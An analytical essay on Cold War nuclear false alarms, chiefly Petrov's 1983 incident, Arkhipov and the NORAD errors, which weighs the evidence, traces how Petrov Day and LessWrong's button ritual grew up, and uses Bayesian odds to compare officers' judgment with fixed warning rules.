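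The best evidence for Blair's view comes from Colonel General Yesin, who was responsible for medium-range missiles at the missile forces' headquarters in 1983. In Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse Interview Gen Col Ivan Yesin*, he recalled exercises in which the senior leaders needed at least three or four minutes to decide. He supposed that after news of an American launch, Andropov would have authorized the use of nuclear weapons from a briefcase carried by two officers, wherever he was. In this part of the interview, Yesin did not say that Andropov would have waited for an explosion.

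Yesin stressed that he was speculating, and the transcript is a rough simultaneous translation. The message he meant may have been what Podvig calls the preliminary command, although the translated words suggest something stronger. He was also answering a question about a real surprise attack in November. His greatest worry was the American Pershing II missiles in Europe, which he thought could reach Moscow in six to eight minutes. In September the United States was still planning to deploy them, as Forden and colleagues note, and Petrov's computer was reporting missiles from American territory, which had much farther to fly.

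Other parts of the interview support Podvig's view. Yesin said that during the November exercise the Soviet Union moved about half of its Pioneer missile launchers out of their bases and hid them in the countryside, so that they would survive if the leaders took too long to decide. This was preparation to retaliate after an attack, even if the force would have preferred to fire sooner.

Podvig's account of Soviet planning therefore looks more likely than Blair's, but he is too confident in calling it certain that someone higher up would have recognized the alarm as false. The higher centres could consult the radars, but they depended on Petrov's centre for the satellite data. If he had confirmed the attack, they would have had a computer warning, confirmation from an engineer who knew the system well, and radars that could not yet be expected to show anything. Podvig admits that "we simply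 don't know" what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or said nothing.

### The Russian statement of 2006

In January 2006, Mattern's group, the Association of World Citizens, gave Petrov an award at a ceremony in the United Nations building in New York. It was not a UN award. Mattern writes that he arranged the presentation at the request of a Danish company making a film about Petrov.

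Russia's mission to the UN responded in a press release dated 19 January, denying that any one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war. According to RFE/RL, the mission insisted that neither country could decide to use nuclear weapons, or even consider it, "on the basis of data from a single source or a system". Several systems had to confirm an attack first, including satellites, ground radars and intelligence reports.

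The mission had an obvious interest in saying this, since Russia had inherited the Soviet arsenal and wanted other governments to trust its control of it. A ceremony in honour of the man who averted a catastrophe implied that Moscow's warning system had once nearly destroyed the world, with only one officer's guess preventing it, and perhaps could do so again. In its press release, the mission offered reassurance about both the past and the present. It gave the same assurance on behalf of the United States, though it was poorly placed to vouch for American procedures.

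The mission's statement may be true even though it is self-interested. Podvig, who has no official position to defend, agrees that one officer at a satellite centre could not have caused a launch. Dvorkin's remark about waiting for the radars also matches the mission's claim about several sources, though as a retired Russian general he is less independent than Podvig.

However, the claim that nobody could even have considered using nuclear weapons is too strong. A validated alarm triggered a conference call so that the leaders could discuss what to do, and Yesin remembered exercises in which they had to decide within minutes. The mission might answer that the General Staff would not have validated an alarm from satellites alone. That is probably right, but it describes the procedure, and a press release cannot show whether officers would have followed it in September 1983.

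### The inquiry and the reprimand

Petrov's superiors were pleased with him at first. In a 1998 interview that Bright Star Sound reproduces, he recalled a general telling him, "We will honor you." Then a commission investigated what had gone wrong and blamed the commanders. Petrov said a subordinate could not be innocent either, because "the subordinate cannot be cleverer than the boss". An award for Petrov would have drawn attention to a fault for which more senior officers and scientists were responsible.

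Petrov received a reprimand instead. He told the BBC that it came a few days after the alarm and concerned mistakes in the logbook, not his decision. By Mattern's account, he had spent five minutes with a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other, which would explain why he wasn't writing. If the reprimand was justified, the log that should be the best record of his actions is incomplete for the minutes that matter most.

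Petrov did not always see his later life as punishment for disobedience, though popular accounts often present it that way. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from the Russian think tank PIR Center, describes the popular version as one in which his deed ended his career. RFE/RL reports that the army moved him to another post, and that he retired early and later had a nervous breakdown. Petrov said in one interview that he had been neither rewarded nor punished, and in another that nobody had forced him out. When he left the military in 1984, he went to work for the institute that had developed the warning system. It would be odd for the institute to hire a man the armed forces considered disgraced, especially one who had rejected its own computer's findings.

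### July or September?

A semi-official Russian history of the country's space and missile defences mentions a serious false alarm in 1983 but dates it to July. It adds that the alarm led to a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer. Podvig thinks this is the Petrov incident and that the month may be wrong.

If he is right, the history supports an important part of the story by showing that the minister learned of the failure. But there may have been two alarms. In that case the satellites had already failed badly about two months before Petrov's shift, and his superiors would have had more reason to doubt them than popular accounts suggest. An earlier alarm would also contradict Petrov, who told a Danish newspaper that, as far as he knew, nothing like his experience had happened before or since. The system was so secretive, though, that he might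 not have known about an alarm on someone else's watch.

### How far Petrov can be trusted

Petrov did not usually claim to have saved the world. When TIME called him in 2015 and mentioned his heroism, he answered, "Nonsense! I was just doing my job." According to Russia Matters, he complained in 2004 that foreigners exaggerated his heroism. But he told the *Daily Mail* that a nuclear war could in principle have broken out, and he admitted that he would once have liked some credit.

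His interviews also conflict on what he was thinking. He told TIME in 2015 that he had not wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war. The same year he told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about that and had only tried to decide whether the computer was reliable. In one interview he said it was difficult to know whether other officers would have acted differently. By 2013 he believed they would have confirmed the attack, because they were professional soldiers and he was the only one on the team with a civilian education.

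Such differences are normal when someone answers the same questions for almost twenty years, sometimes through interpreters. They concern his motives and his colleagues more than the events. In the main interviews he described five reported launches, a telephone call to say that the alarm was false, and real doubt about whether he was right. This doubt makes him more believable, since a man inventing a heroic story would probably have claimed to be more certain.

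Others confirm the core of Petrov's account. Colonel General Yury Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, heard Petrov's report at the time and was the first to make the incident public in the 1990s. According to the AP, he had not supported Petrov in 1983, so he had no obvious reason to make up a story that made Petrov a hero. A former CIA official, whom *Dateline NBC* did not name, said that Russian and other sources had confirmed the incident and that it fitted what the agency knew of the warning system. Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account.

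The satellites therefore almost certainly reported an attack that was not happening, and Petrov told his superiors that he thought the report was false. Petrov's account is the only evidence that he was uncertain and that he believed anyone else on duty would have confirmed the attack. His interviews cannot show whether his superiors took the alarm seriously before he called.

The General Staff's duty log for that night might show when the automatic alarm arrived, whether anyone began to set up a call with Andropov, and whether Petrov's report or the empty radar screens ended the matter. The investigating commission's findings should include the data the satellites sent and the times of the computer's messages, and might also explain the July date. An easier place to start is London, where King's Collections' *Interview with Stanislav Petrov* (2007) lists a 55-page transcript in English.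 In it, Petrov discusses his duties, how the command centre processed its information, and the system's trouble telling missiles from spots of light.

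## How the refusal stories became famous

Americans read about the NORAD false alarms in newspapers within days or weeks, when almost nobody outside the Soviet armed forces had heard of Arkhipov or Petrov. The two Soviet officers are now far better known than the American officers, whom few people could name. Both have received awards and been the subject of films, and a yearly holiday honors Petrov.

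### Conferences, films and prizes

The story of B-59 reached a wide public through the Havana conference of October 2002, which the National Security Archive organized. Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, introduced his remark that Arkhipov "saved the world" as a "sound bite". Krulwich left out that description when he quoted the remark in 2016. The Archive has since written that the incident "has inspired many sensationalist accounts".

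A PBS documentary, *Missile Crisis: The Man Who Saved the World*, mixes interviews with dramatized scenes. It features Arkhipov's wife, Olga, and the submarine commander Ryurik Ketov. Krulwich reports that both had heard about a confrontation from Arkhipov himself. So Arkhipov apparently told people in private what he left out of his public talk in 1997. Because Olga and Ketov both depend on his account, they are not independent witnesses.

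Petrov became known through newspaper and television interviews. BBC News headlined its 2013 profile of him "the man who may have saved the world". NTI, which recommends that profile to its readers, titled its own version "The Man Who Saved the World", though the last sentence includes "may have".

The Association of World Citizens gave Petrov a trophy and $1,000 in 2004, according to Yudkowsky (2007), in *9/26 is Petrov Day*. In January 2006 it held a ceremony at the United Nations building, to which Russia's mission objected. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and nuclear weapons, gave a prize to Arkhipov's relatives in 2017, according to LessWrong's *Petrov Day*. It gave Petrov a posthumous award in 2018, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Petrov had died in May 2017, but the news did not reach LessWrong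 until four months later.

### Petrov Day

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superhuman AI, proposed the holiday on 26 September 2007 in an essay on Overcoming Bias, a blog about human reasoning. He asked readers to "take a minute to not destroy the world" and did not mention AI. *Petrov Day* (Kimer, 2007) reposted part of the essay two days later.

The post stated as fact that Soviet policy was launch on warning, which Podvig disputes. It also said that Petrov had judged the alarm false "based solely" on his belief that the United States would not attack with five missiles. A commenter pointed out that Petrov had also mentioned the lack of confirmation from ground radars and the newness of the system. Other readers objected to the phrase "destroy the world", and Yudkowsky conceded the point. Anders Sandberg, who studies global catastrophes, thought a full-scale nuclear war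 would probably not have ended humanity or civilization. Seven years later, the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Petrov Day* (2014) still opened with the claim that "the human species nearly came to an end".

In the same comment thread, Carl Shulman proposed an award for averting very large disasters, with Petrov as the first winner. He complained that Petrov's later life, on a pension that Yudkowsky put at $200 a month, created "horribly perverse" incentives for anyone in a similar position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom liked the idea of an award and said he would send Petrov a small donation. Ten years later, the Future of Life Institute's awards did roughly what Shulman wanted, though there is no evidence that they grew out of this exchange.

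AI became part of the story through ceremonies that readers invented. A shared house in Boston held one in 2013, and Jim Babcock published a revised script in *Petrov Day is September 26* (2014). Its stated purpose was to make catastrophic risk "emotionally salient" by placing it in history. Participants light candles for advances such as writing and the scientific method, lighting each candle from the one before. Secular Solstice's *Ritual Report* describes a gathering where a holder stuffed with matches stood for AI. Participants held the candle for computation close to the matches and then chose not to light them. The writer worried that this felt underwhelming, because nobody was tempted to light the matches.

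A red button was one answer to that problem. Arnold (2016), in *Petrov Day*, says that several groups used one that year. In one version, pressing it ended the group's own party. In another, each of two parties had a button that ended the other party after a two-minute countdown, which left time to retaliate.

Petrov Day gatherings continue. *Austin TX Petrov Day and Potluck 2025* (2025) offered bonus points for dishes on the theme. The latest script, *A new version of the Petrov Day booklet* (2026), takes 60 to 80 minutes. Its compiler cut most of the AI research papers to use it with friends who do not worry about AI, and added the expiry of New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia.

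### LessWrong's button

LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's early essays, moved the button online in 2019. The organizers gave selected users codes that could take down the site's front page for 24 hours. They changed the exercise almost every year.

| Year | What users could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 125 users could take down the front page | Nobody did |
| 2020 | About 270 users could take down the front page | One did, after a hoax message |
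| 2021 | 100 users from each of two forums could take down the other forum's page | Nobody did |
| 2022 | Users above a falling score threshold could act anonymously | The front page went down twice |
| 2023 | Users voted on Petrov's main virtue and could then override the majority | 31 of 181 tried to override it |
| 2024 | Volunteers played generals and warning officers | No launches, and one outage caused by a bug |

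*Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (Pace, 2020) reproduces the email in which the organizers told users that they had "the opportunity to not destroy LessWrong". Then someone posing as an administrator sent a message saying that the page would go down unless at least five chosen users entered their codes within half an hour. One user believed it and entered his. The hoax imitated 1983 better than anything the organizers had planned, because it pressed someone to act quickly on a false but plausible report, though Petrov had doubted the report he received.

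Only 30 of the 100 chosen LessWrong users had opened the email in 2021, according to *Petrov Day Retrospective* (Ruby, 2021), so the restraint that year is less impressive than it looks. Ruby, who ran the event, still counted it as a failure because some of the chosen users had not wanted to take part.

The following year LessWrong let anyone with a high enough score from other users' votes press the button anonymously, and lowered the required score through the day. The page went down in less than three hours. Ruby (2022) explains in *Petrov Day Retrospective* that a coding error had allowed users with a score of exactly zero to launch. The organizers restored the page, but another coding error took the whole site offline the next morning. That evening, when the required score had dropped to 200, somebody pressed the button on purpose. Ruby's first lesson concerned "shoddy engineering by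 well-intentioned engineers", a description that also fits the real false alarms fairly well.

In 2023, users were given a poll instead of a button. *Petrov Day Retrospective, 2023* (Ruby, 2023) reports that when asked which virtue mattered most, 57 percent of the 252 who answered chose avoiding actions that make the destruction of civilization noticeably more likely. Ruby then told all users, including those in the majority, for whom it was false, that their choice was in the minority, and offered them a link to impose it on everyone the next year.

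The 2024 game came closest to Petrov's job. Two players, one on each side, saw a missile count every hour and had ten minutes to report an attack or an all-clear. Both reported all clear every time and earned 1,000 points. However, Arnold and Pace (2024) mention in *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* that one player had sent an instruction to report an attack if the count passed a certain number. Given the numbers the program could show, this rule had about a 40 percent chance of producing a false alarm. The organizers did not count that hour because the site had been down. A commenter worked out that the best strategy was to report all clear whatever the display showed, which would make an officer in a real warning centre useless.

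In 2025 LessWrong put *The Illustrated Petrov Day Ceremony* (2025), an animated version of the candle ritual, on its front page.

### Did the exercise teach the wrong lesson?

In 2021, the sharpest critics said that all the pressure in the exercise was on members to obey, whereas Petrov had resisted pressure. Each code identified its owner, and Ruby admitted that pressing the button could damage someone's job prospects in the community. One critic wrote that the ritual showed members would "fall in line and do what they are told".

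Ruby replied that the most important thing about Petrov was that he "didn't press the metaphorical button" when he could have. Another member answered that the same was true of Stalin, Mao and every other leader with nuclear weapons since 1945, and that Petrov stood out because he was uncertain and had reason to expect punishment. The critics have the stronger argument, because leaving a website alone takes no judgment when nobody gives you a reason to break it.

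Others objected that the organizers had involved people without asking them, and the EA Forum's organizer apologized in *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* (2021) to anyone the event had stressed. A participant in *How would you run the Petrov Day game* drew a more radical lesson from Petrov and Arkhipov, that "there should be no button at all".

Both sides in 2021 wrongly said that Petrov had kept the warning from his superiors. Ruby wrote that Petrov chose not to relay it. One of the critics agreed, and added that he could have passed it up with his opinion that it was false and let his superiors decide. That is close to what happened, except that the computer passed the warning up automatically. Yudkowsky's 2007 post had correctly said that Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors, so the mistake spread later, among people who had been celebrating him for years.

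Another choice in the 2023 poll was "accurately reporting your epistemic state", which means telling people what you believe and how sure you are. Some voters argued that this was Petrov's real virtue. This description is closer to the record than concealment is, but it doesn't quite fit either, because by his own account he told headquarters that the system was malfunctioning when he privately thought the odds were even.

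The organizers never agreed on an answer. After the 2024 game, Arnold argued for the skill of quickly making sense of a confusing situation, and Pace argued for taking ultimate responsibility for one's actions.

### What the retellings left out

Krulwich concludes that "it all came down to Arkhipov" and that everyone agrees Arkhipov stopped the captain, Savitsky. He quotes Orlov's memory of Savitsky's outburst, but Orlov also wrote that Savitsky controlled himself. Krulwich has the second in command approve the order, though none of the men aboard is on record as saying this happened. He describes the officer who guarded the torpedo only as a guard, with no say in whether to fire it. He also sets the whole dispute underwater rather than on the tower, where Ketov placed it, and so leaves out the blocked stairway and the American signal lamp.

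NTI's account of Petrov also leaves out most of the other people involved. It describes a notification of a single missile but omits the four later launch warnings, the automatic report to higher command, the radars that could check the warning, and the officers who took his call. It also doesn't mention the conflicting estimates of how long he took to decide.

These cuts all make the remaining man look indispensable, whether or not he was. Someone telling the story in 300 words will naturally leave out the minor characters, but in these cases they were the other people who might have stopped a mistake.

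Early accounts are not always better than later ones. The submarine commanders' 1962 report and Arkhipov's 1997 talk have gaps because officers were protecting themselves or the Navy, and the later accounts have gaps because writers wanted a clear story.

### Why nobody celebrates the NORAD officers

NTI's page on Petrov is part of a collection called *Heroes and Hiccups*. The collection's other titles include "When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII" and "Cheerios and Finding Lost Nukes", but none refers to the NORAD alarms.

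The simplest explanation is that nobody knows which officer to celebrate. Brown's memos to Carter described the officers by their posts, and so many of them spotted the errors that it would be hard to single one out. None is known to have suffered for getting it right. The government also quickly explained the June alarms, blaming a computer chip, so reporters had no secret to uncover twenty years later.

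Brzezinski is the person people remember from the American alarms. He did not detect the error, but he was a named official with a story about a phone call in the middle of the night.

The closest American counterpart to Petrov may be the Pentagon duty officer who, on 3 October 1979, decided against a NUCFLASH call that the procedure required. The officer departed from the rules more clearly than Petrov did. Odom, whose memo is the main source, does not present the officer as a hero, and no journalist seems to have looked for one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated the general difficulty of drawing attention to disasters that don't happen by remarking that about a million cars in Paris had not burned that day.

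### The disputed launch order on Okinawa

An account from Okinawa, Japan, makes a better hero story than any of these, but the events may never have happened. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Okinawa missiles of October* (2015), the former airman John Bordne says that American crews there were ordered to launch 32 nuclear missiles at the height of the Cuban crisis, and that the officers on duty did not carry out the order. If he is right, they refused an actual launch order, unlike Petrov or the NORAD officers.

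Bordne served in the 873rd Tactical Missile Squadron. According to a Kyodo News report, *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, the order came by radio several hours into a shift that began at midnight on 28 October 1962. Bordne says all the codes matched. Captain Bassett, the senior officer on the shift, took charge, assuming that the other seven crews had received the same order. He telephoned the major who had sent it, and the major, sounding strained, then broadcast a new coded instruction to stand down. One lieutenant, whose missiles were all aimed at Russia, had refused to accept that Bassett could overrule the major.

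The *Bulletin*'s writer took some care over Bordne's account. In a passage carried by History News Network, he describes a three-hour interview, more than 50 emails and a chapter of Bordne's unpublished memoir. All of these sources come from Bordne, who heard only one side of at least one of the telephone calls. Kyodo also had testimony from other veterans, and Truthout's *Seconds Away From Midnight* draws on interviews with Bordne and two other men who served at the missile sites, Horn and Havemann.

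Other missile veterans reject Bordne's account. The head of an association for men who had served with such missiles asked anyone who knew about the story to contact Travis Tritten, a reporter for the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*. The paper published the resulting article in December 2015 under the headline "Cold War Missileers Refute Okinawa Near-launch".

"Refute" is a strong word, since a man who was off duty that night cannot know what came over the radio. But Bordne describes a broadcast to eight crews, followed by calls in which the other launch officers confirmed that they had fired nothing. Dozens of people should have known about it, and the rest of the unit would surely have heard. So many colleagues had heard nothing that the story is in serious doubt. The claim is unproven, though testimony from the other launch officers or a record of the two coded messages could settle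 the matter.

Some writers have repeated the Okinawa story with growing confidence. In *The Okinawa missiles of October*, a blog post about the *Bulletin* article, Zimmerman wrote that the story "is not confirmed" but ended the same sentence by describing the base as "mere seconds" from launching. *Training and Deployment of America's Nuclear Cold Warriors in Asia*, a later article about Army veterans on the island, lists "an erroneous launch order" that "almost started a nuclear war" among the known dangers, with no qualification in that passage. Writers also dropped the caveats from the Petrov and Arkhipov stories, but those stories had firmer evidence to begin with.

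### The case for a simple story

Defenders of Petrov Day can accept most of these corrections. Societies build monuments to people who win wars, and the *2025 Petrov day speech* (2025) argues that those who prevent wars deserve at least as much. More people will remember a man at a desk who doubted a computer than will read a command chronology. Shulman's point about incentives also holds whether or not Petrov's decision changed history. If the armed forces and the public honour an officer for reporting a doubt, other officers have a little more reason to do the same.

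Ruby offered a good version of the norm in 2021: people should use their own judgment to avoid destructive actions, but should not take such actions on their own judgment alone. The evidence supports using Petrov as an example, since he told his superiors what he thought of the warning and they remained free to check it. Arkhipov, if Ketov is right, did something similar by persuading a captain to look again.

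Simplifying these stories does harm when it changes the norm they convey. An officer who believes that Petrov saved the world by keeping an alarm to himself has learned to withhold information from the people who would need it most in a real attack. A reader who only gets the number of missiles wrong can still learn something useful.

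## How the people involved judged the warnings false

Petrov gave reasons for judging the warning false, although popular accounts often attribute his decision to instinct and he sometimes encouraged them. RFE/RL quotes him as saying, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." The American officers of 1979 and 1980 also gave reasons. Between them, they and Petrov had six grounds for doubt, some much better than others.

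### An attack too small to be real

Petrov's best-known reason was that the computer reported only five missiles. In an interview that the Sun Journal carried in 2004, he said this fitted neither his training nor his logic, because an American first strike would involve hundreds. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) gives this as his main reason. Five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet ability to retaliate, so firing them would have invited a devastating reply for almost no gain. The launches also appeared one after another, at a rate of one a minute, and a country trying to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos would have been unlikely to fire so slowly. Forden and colleagues think the launches appeared in sequence because different clouds began to reflect sunlight in turn.

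Few other officers could have used this argument. In June 1980 SAC's display showed two missiles, then 200 missiles eighteen seconds later. In November 1979 the simulated raid was as large as a real one would have been, so its size was a reason to believe the warning.

A warning of a small attack also allows more patience, even if the attack turns out to be real. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they would presumably have taken it for an accident.

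### Sensors that detected nothing

A missing detection is strong evidence against an attack only if a working sensor should have detected the attack by then. The American officers had such evidence, because their satellites should have detected a launch almost at once. Petrov mostly lacked it when he telephoned his superiors, because his ground radars could not yet have detected missiles from Montana. RFE/RL and Physics Today both list the radars among his reasons, but the empty radar screens became good evidence only during the wait that followed.

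The satellite's image gave Petrov a better check. According to Podvig, the operators could look at the image as well as the computer's result, and the image did not confirm a launch. BBC News writes that "satellite radar operators" told Petrov they had registered no missiles. These were probably the people watching the image, since the satellites detected launches by infrared, not radar.

The image came from the same satellite as the alarm, so it could not expose every fault in the sensor. But it did test the computer program, and Podvig reports that the investigating commission blamed the program for misreading the signal in difficult light. The BBC describes the operators who checked the image as only a support service and says the protocol required a decision based on the computer's output, so Petrov was not supposed to rely on the visual check, even though it was his best evidence.

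### Displays that made no sense

Hart and Goldwater explained that a real attack would have appeared on American screens in a predictable order, with satellites detecting it before radars. In June 1980 the screens showed missiles that disappeared and then came back as a different type. An officer could notice this without help, but had to telephone other command posts to learn that they were seeing different numbers.

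A training scenario has no such flaws, because its designers want it to look like an attack. Podvig describes a Soviet case from 13 January 1978, when the commander of a radar site in the Far East demonstrated the system to a visiting senior party official. He ran its combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre called it off about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land. Podvig does not explain how its officers knew the alarm was false.

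### Equipment with a bad record

The satellite system formally entered service in December 1982, nine months before Petrov's alarm. Podvig writes that Soviet operators knew their warning equipment was unreliable, and that alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. This made people more willing to treat an odd signal as a malfunction.

Petrov told TIME in 2015 that the warning system's builders had meant to "rule out the possibility of false alarms". But the BBC reports that the strength of the alert was part of what made him suspicious. The target had passed every one of the computer's checks, and he was not sure that this was possible in the circumstances. His reasoning makes sense if genuine launches rarely scored so well, but only someone who knew how the system usually behaved could have used it. A perfect score would normally make an alert more credible.

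A high certainty score can mislead. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that when the Greenland radar picked up the rising moon in 1960, it reported a massive attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. That figure presumably measured how well the echo matched the possibilities the radar's designers had considered, which did not include the moon.

Distrusting the equipment has a drawback, because a real attack might also begin with a malfunction. The senators worried that stray data might precede a real attack, which Podvig compares in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* to what people would now call a cyberattack. He points out that training officers to expect this could seriously affect their judgment. An officer with that training might mistake nonsensical data for the start of an attack.

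### The political situation

"Political relations with the United States couldn't have been any worse at the time," Petrov told an interviewer in 2004, but he still thought that anyone who launched such an attack would have to be "completely crazy". According to Podvig, Soviet planners expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war. An attack on an ordinary night therefore seemed unlikely to Petrov even in 1983, though it might have seemed more likely to a superior who shared the KGB's fear of a surprise attack.

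Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* reports that during the moonrise alarm of 1960, Slemon, the officer who had to make the decision at NORAD, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon reasoned that the Soviets would not bomb their own leader. The story may not be fully reliable, as Wright notes that accounts of that night differ, with some describing a calm check of the system and others "a sense of panic".

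### The cost of a mistaken report

Petrov thought the odds were even that the warning was real, but he did not want to be responsible for starting a world war. That reluctance affected how sure he needed to be before confirming an attack, but it was not evidence about whether the missiles were real.

He also told the BBC that nobody could have corrected his mistake. That was probably too pessimistic if he meant a false confirmation, since the radars would have shown no missiles. But the two mistakes were still unequal. If he had dismissed a real attack, the radars would have detected the missiles within minutes, and the Soviet Union could still have retaliated with its surviving missiles. If he had confirmed a false one, frightened leaders would have had to decide what to do before the radars could show that there was no attack.

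Unlike Petrov, SAC's duty controller had more to lose by waiting than by acting, because a needless alert would waste some fuel and sleep, while a late one could mean losing the bombers. Concern about making a mistake therefore led Petrov to hold back and SAC to act, though both had reason to doubt what they saw.

### What the rules required

The formal criteria used only some of these grounds. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) reconstruct the American thresholds from Cold War studies. An indication from one sensor system led to a missile display conference, and support from a second system led to a threat assessment conference. The president would join a missile attack conference only if NORAD then had high confidence in the warning.

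Officers sometimes convened threat assessment conferences on less evidence. They did so on 3 October 1979, when a single radar had produced the warning, and in November 1979 and June 1980, when no sensor had detected an attack.

The criteria also became looser in a crisis. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's finding that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning information about whether an enemy was likely to attack. Positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already supply one, so a false alarm from one sensor system could supply the other. Blair also found that NORAD, worried about sabotage and jamming, was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack. Read literally, these rules meant that intelligence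 and a failed radar could have been enough for high confidence, even if no sensor had detected an attack.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's data to estimate that, under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. The estimate does not cover whether people would believe the alarm.

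SAC's old rule was to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. This was the lowest threshold of all, and none of the six grounds for judging a warning false could prevent that first step.

### Why designers prefer fixed rules

Hart and Goldwater gave the main argument for checklists, which was that officers in a real attack would be under so much pressure that they would need procedures prepared in advance. Commanders can also rehearse a fixed rule and know roughly what every shift will do, whereas individual judgment may vary with who is on duty and how tired he is.

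*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* distinguishes missed signals from false alerts. With the same sensors, a rule that reduces one usually increases the other. A government can reasonably want to set that balance itself, well before an alarm, rather than leave it to a lieutenant colonel on night duty. Petrov must have understood this, because he had written the emergency protocol himself, according to the Sun Journal.

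The senators still asked whether anyone could write checklists for every possible scenario, and whether controllers had the training to balance checklists against "sound judgment", but they left both questions open. Podvig thinks the events of June 1980 show how easily a checklist overrides judgment. He suggests that it might have helped to include an option such as "I don't trust this thing", which the officers did not feel able to invent on the spot. He also doubts that judgment is independent of the rules, since people who work under procedures that assume a Soviet attack at any minute will assume the same when they read the screen.

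A Soviet malfunction in the mid-1970s gives some reason for more optimism. Podvig describes how the command centres of the missile forces received an automatic order to go on combat alert, though not to launch. Only one of about thirty centres obeyed. The others recognized the order as an error and did not follow the standard procedure.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how grounds for doubt can combine. The prior odds are the odds that an alarm comes from an attack rather than a fault, before anyone studies the details. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the probability of the observed pattern in an attack, divided by its probability in a fault, to give the posterior odds.

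All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that the prior odds of attack to fault are 1 to 1,000. The screen shows a few missiles in a confused pattern, which has a probability of 0.01 if there is an attack and 0.5 if there is a fault. The posterior odds are:

(1 / 1,000) × (0.01 / 0.5) = 1 / 50,000

In a crisis an attack is more plausible from the start. If the prior odds are 1 to 10, the same screen gives:

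(1 / 10) × (0.01 / 0.5) = 1 / 500

The evidence has not changed, but an attack is now a hundred times likelier.

The example also shows that SAC's rule was defensible. If losing the bombers would be more than 50,000 times as bad as a needless alert, the crews should run to their aircraft even when the odds of an attack are only 1 to 50,000. A controller could sensibly give that order while believing the warning was false, but it would make no sense to tell a president at those odds that an attack was under way.

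Petrov's own estimate, 50-50, was very different. If the small number of missiles had made an attack fifty times less likely, as in the example, he would have had to start at 50 to 1 in favour of an attack to end at even odds. The computer's report of the highest reliability may have impressed him that much, but he more likely said "50-50" because he did not know.

Real prior odds would be almost as uncertain. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told President Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had assessed his confidence in the warning as "no" each time. He must have counted only serious ones, since Hart and Goldwater list 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979 alone. That record gives some idea of how often the equipment fails, but almost none of how often an attack occurs or what one looks like on the screen, because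 there has never been one. *Bayesian Updating* warns that probabilities based on so little evidence may be "fuzzy".

### Where the reasoning fails

The result depends heavily on what the officer expects an attack and a fault to look like. The table shows the same calculation with other invented numbers.

| What the officer sees and assumes | Probability in an attack | Probability in a fault | Odds of attack, calm period | Odds of attack, crisis |
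|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few missiles; assumes a real attack would be large | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 to 50,000 | 1 to 500 |
| A few missiles; thinks a small first strike plausible | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 to 2,000 | 1 to 20 |
| A complete, realistic raid; assumes faults rarely look like this | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 to 20 | 5 to 1 |

The last row resembles November 1979. Ordinary faults almost never create the appearance of a full-scale raid, but test software does so on purpose. During a crisis, an officer who did not know about the test could reason correctly and still conclude that an attack was probably under way. Harold Brown's remedy, in the memo that Odom forwarded, was to warn everyone concerned before anyone connected the test computer to the main system, which would correct the officer's mistaken assumption. Without such a warning, the officer has to rely on the sensors.

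The middle row is a decapitating strike, meant to kill a country's leaders and destroy its command posts before they can order retaliation. It might need only a few missiles, so it could look like a fault on a screen. Soviet planners took the danger seriously enough to build backup command centres and the Perimeter system. Petrov's conclusion was still reasonable, because ICBMs took half an hour to arrive, which made them a poor choice for such a strike. An officer who saw five missiles rising from a submarine near the coast would have much less reason to dismiss them.

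Officers can also count the same evidence more than once. A new piece of evidence should change the odds again only if it could have turned out differently from the last. In November 1979 several command posts displayed the same attack because NORAD had sent it to all of them, so their agreement added almost no evidence that the attack was real.

### Which grounds could become rules

Of the ways to judge a warning false, comparing sensors was the easiest to turn into a rule, and SAC made it one after June 1980. The Soviet Union made a similar change in hardware. According to Forden and colleagues, it apparently began keeping a backup satellite over the Atlantic in 1984 so that it could watch the American missile fields from two angles, at least one of which would be free of reflections.

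A program could also reject some impossible displays, such as ICBMs landing sooner than their flight time allows. A simple SAC rule requiring extra confirmation of any warning from equipment that had raised a false alarm that week might have kept its crews in their barracks on 6 June.

The size of an apparent attack is a poor basis for a rule about which warnings to dismiss. If an enemy learned that officers always dismissed warnings of fewer than ten missiles, it could begin a war by launching fewer than ten. Individual judgment is harder to exploit because it is harder to predict.

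NORAD's rules took the political situation into account, but as Blair describes them, intelligence could only strengthen the case that an attack was under way. The formula could not include a fact like Khrushchev's visit to New York, which was evidence against an attack. Planners can also account in advance for the harm a mistake would do, by choosing how much evidence each step requires. They cannot easily do this for a case they have assumed won't happen, such as an alert rated most reliable that the duty officer thinks has an even chance of being false.

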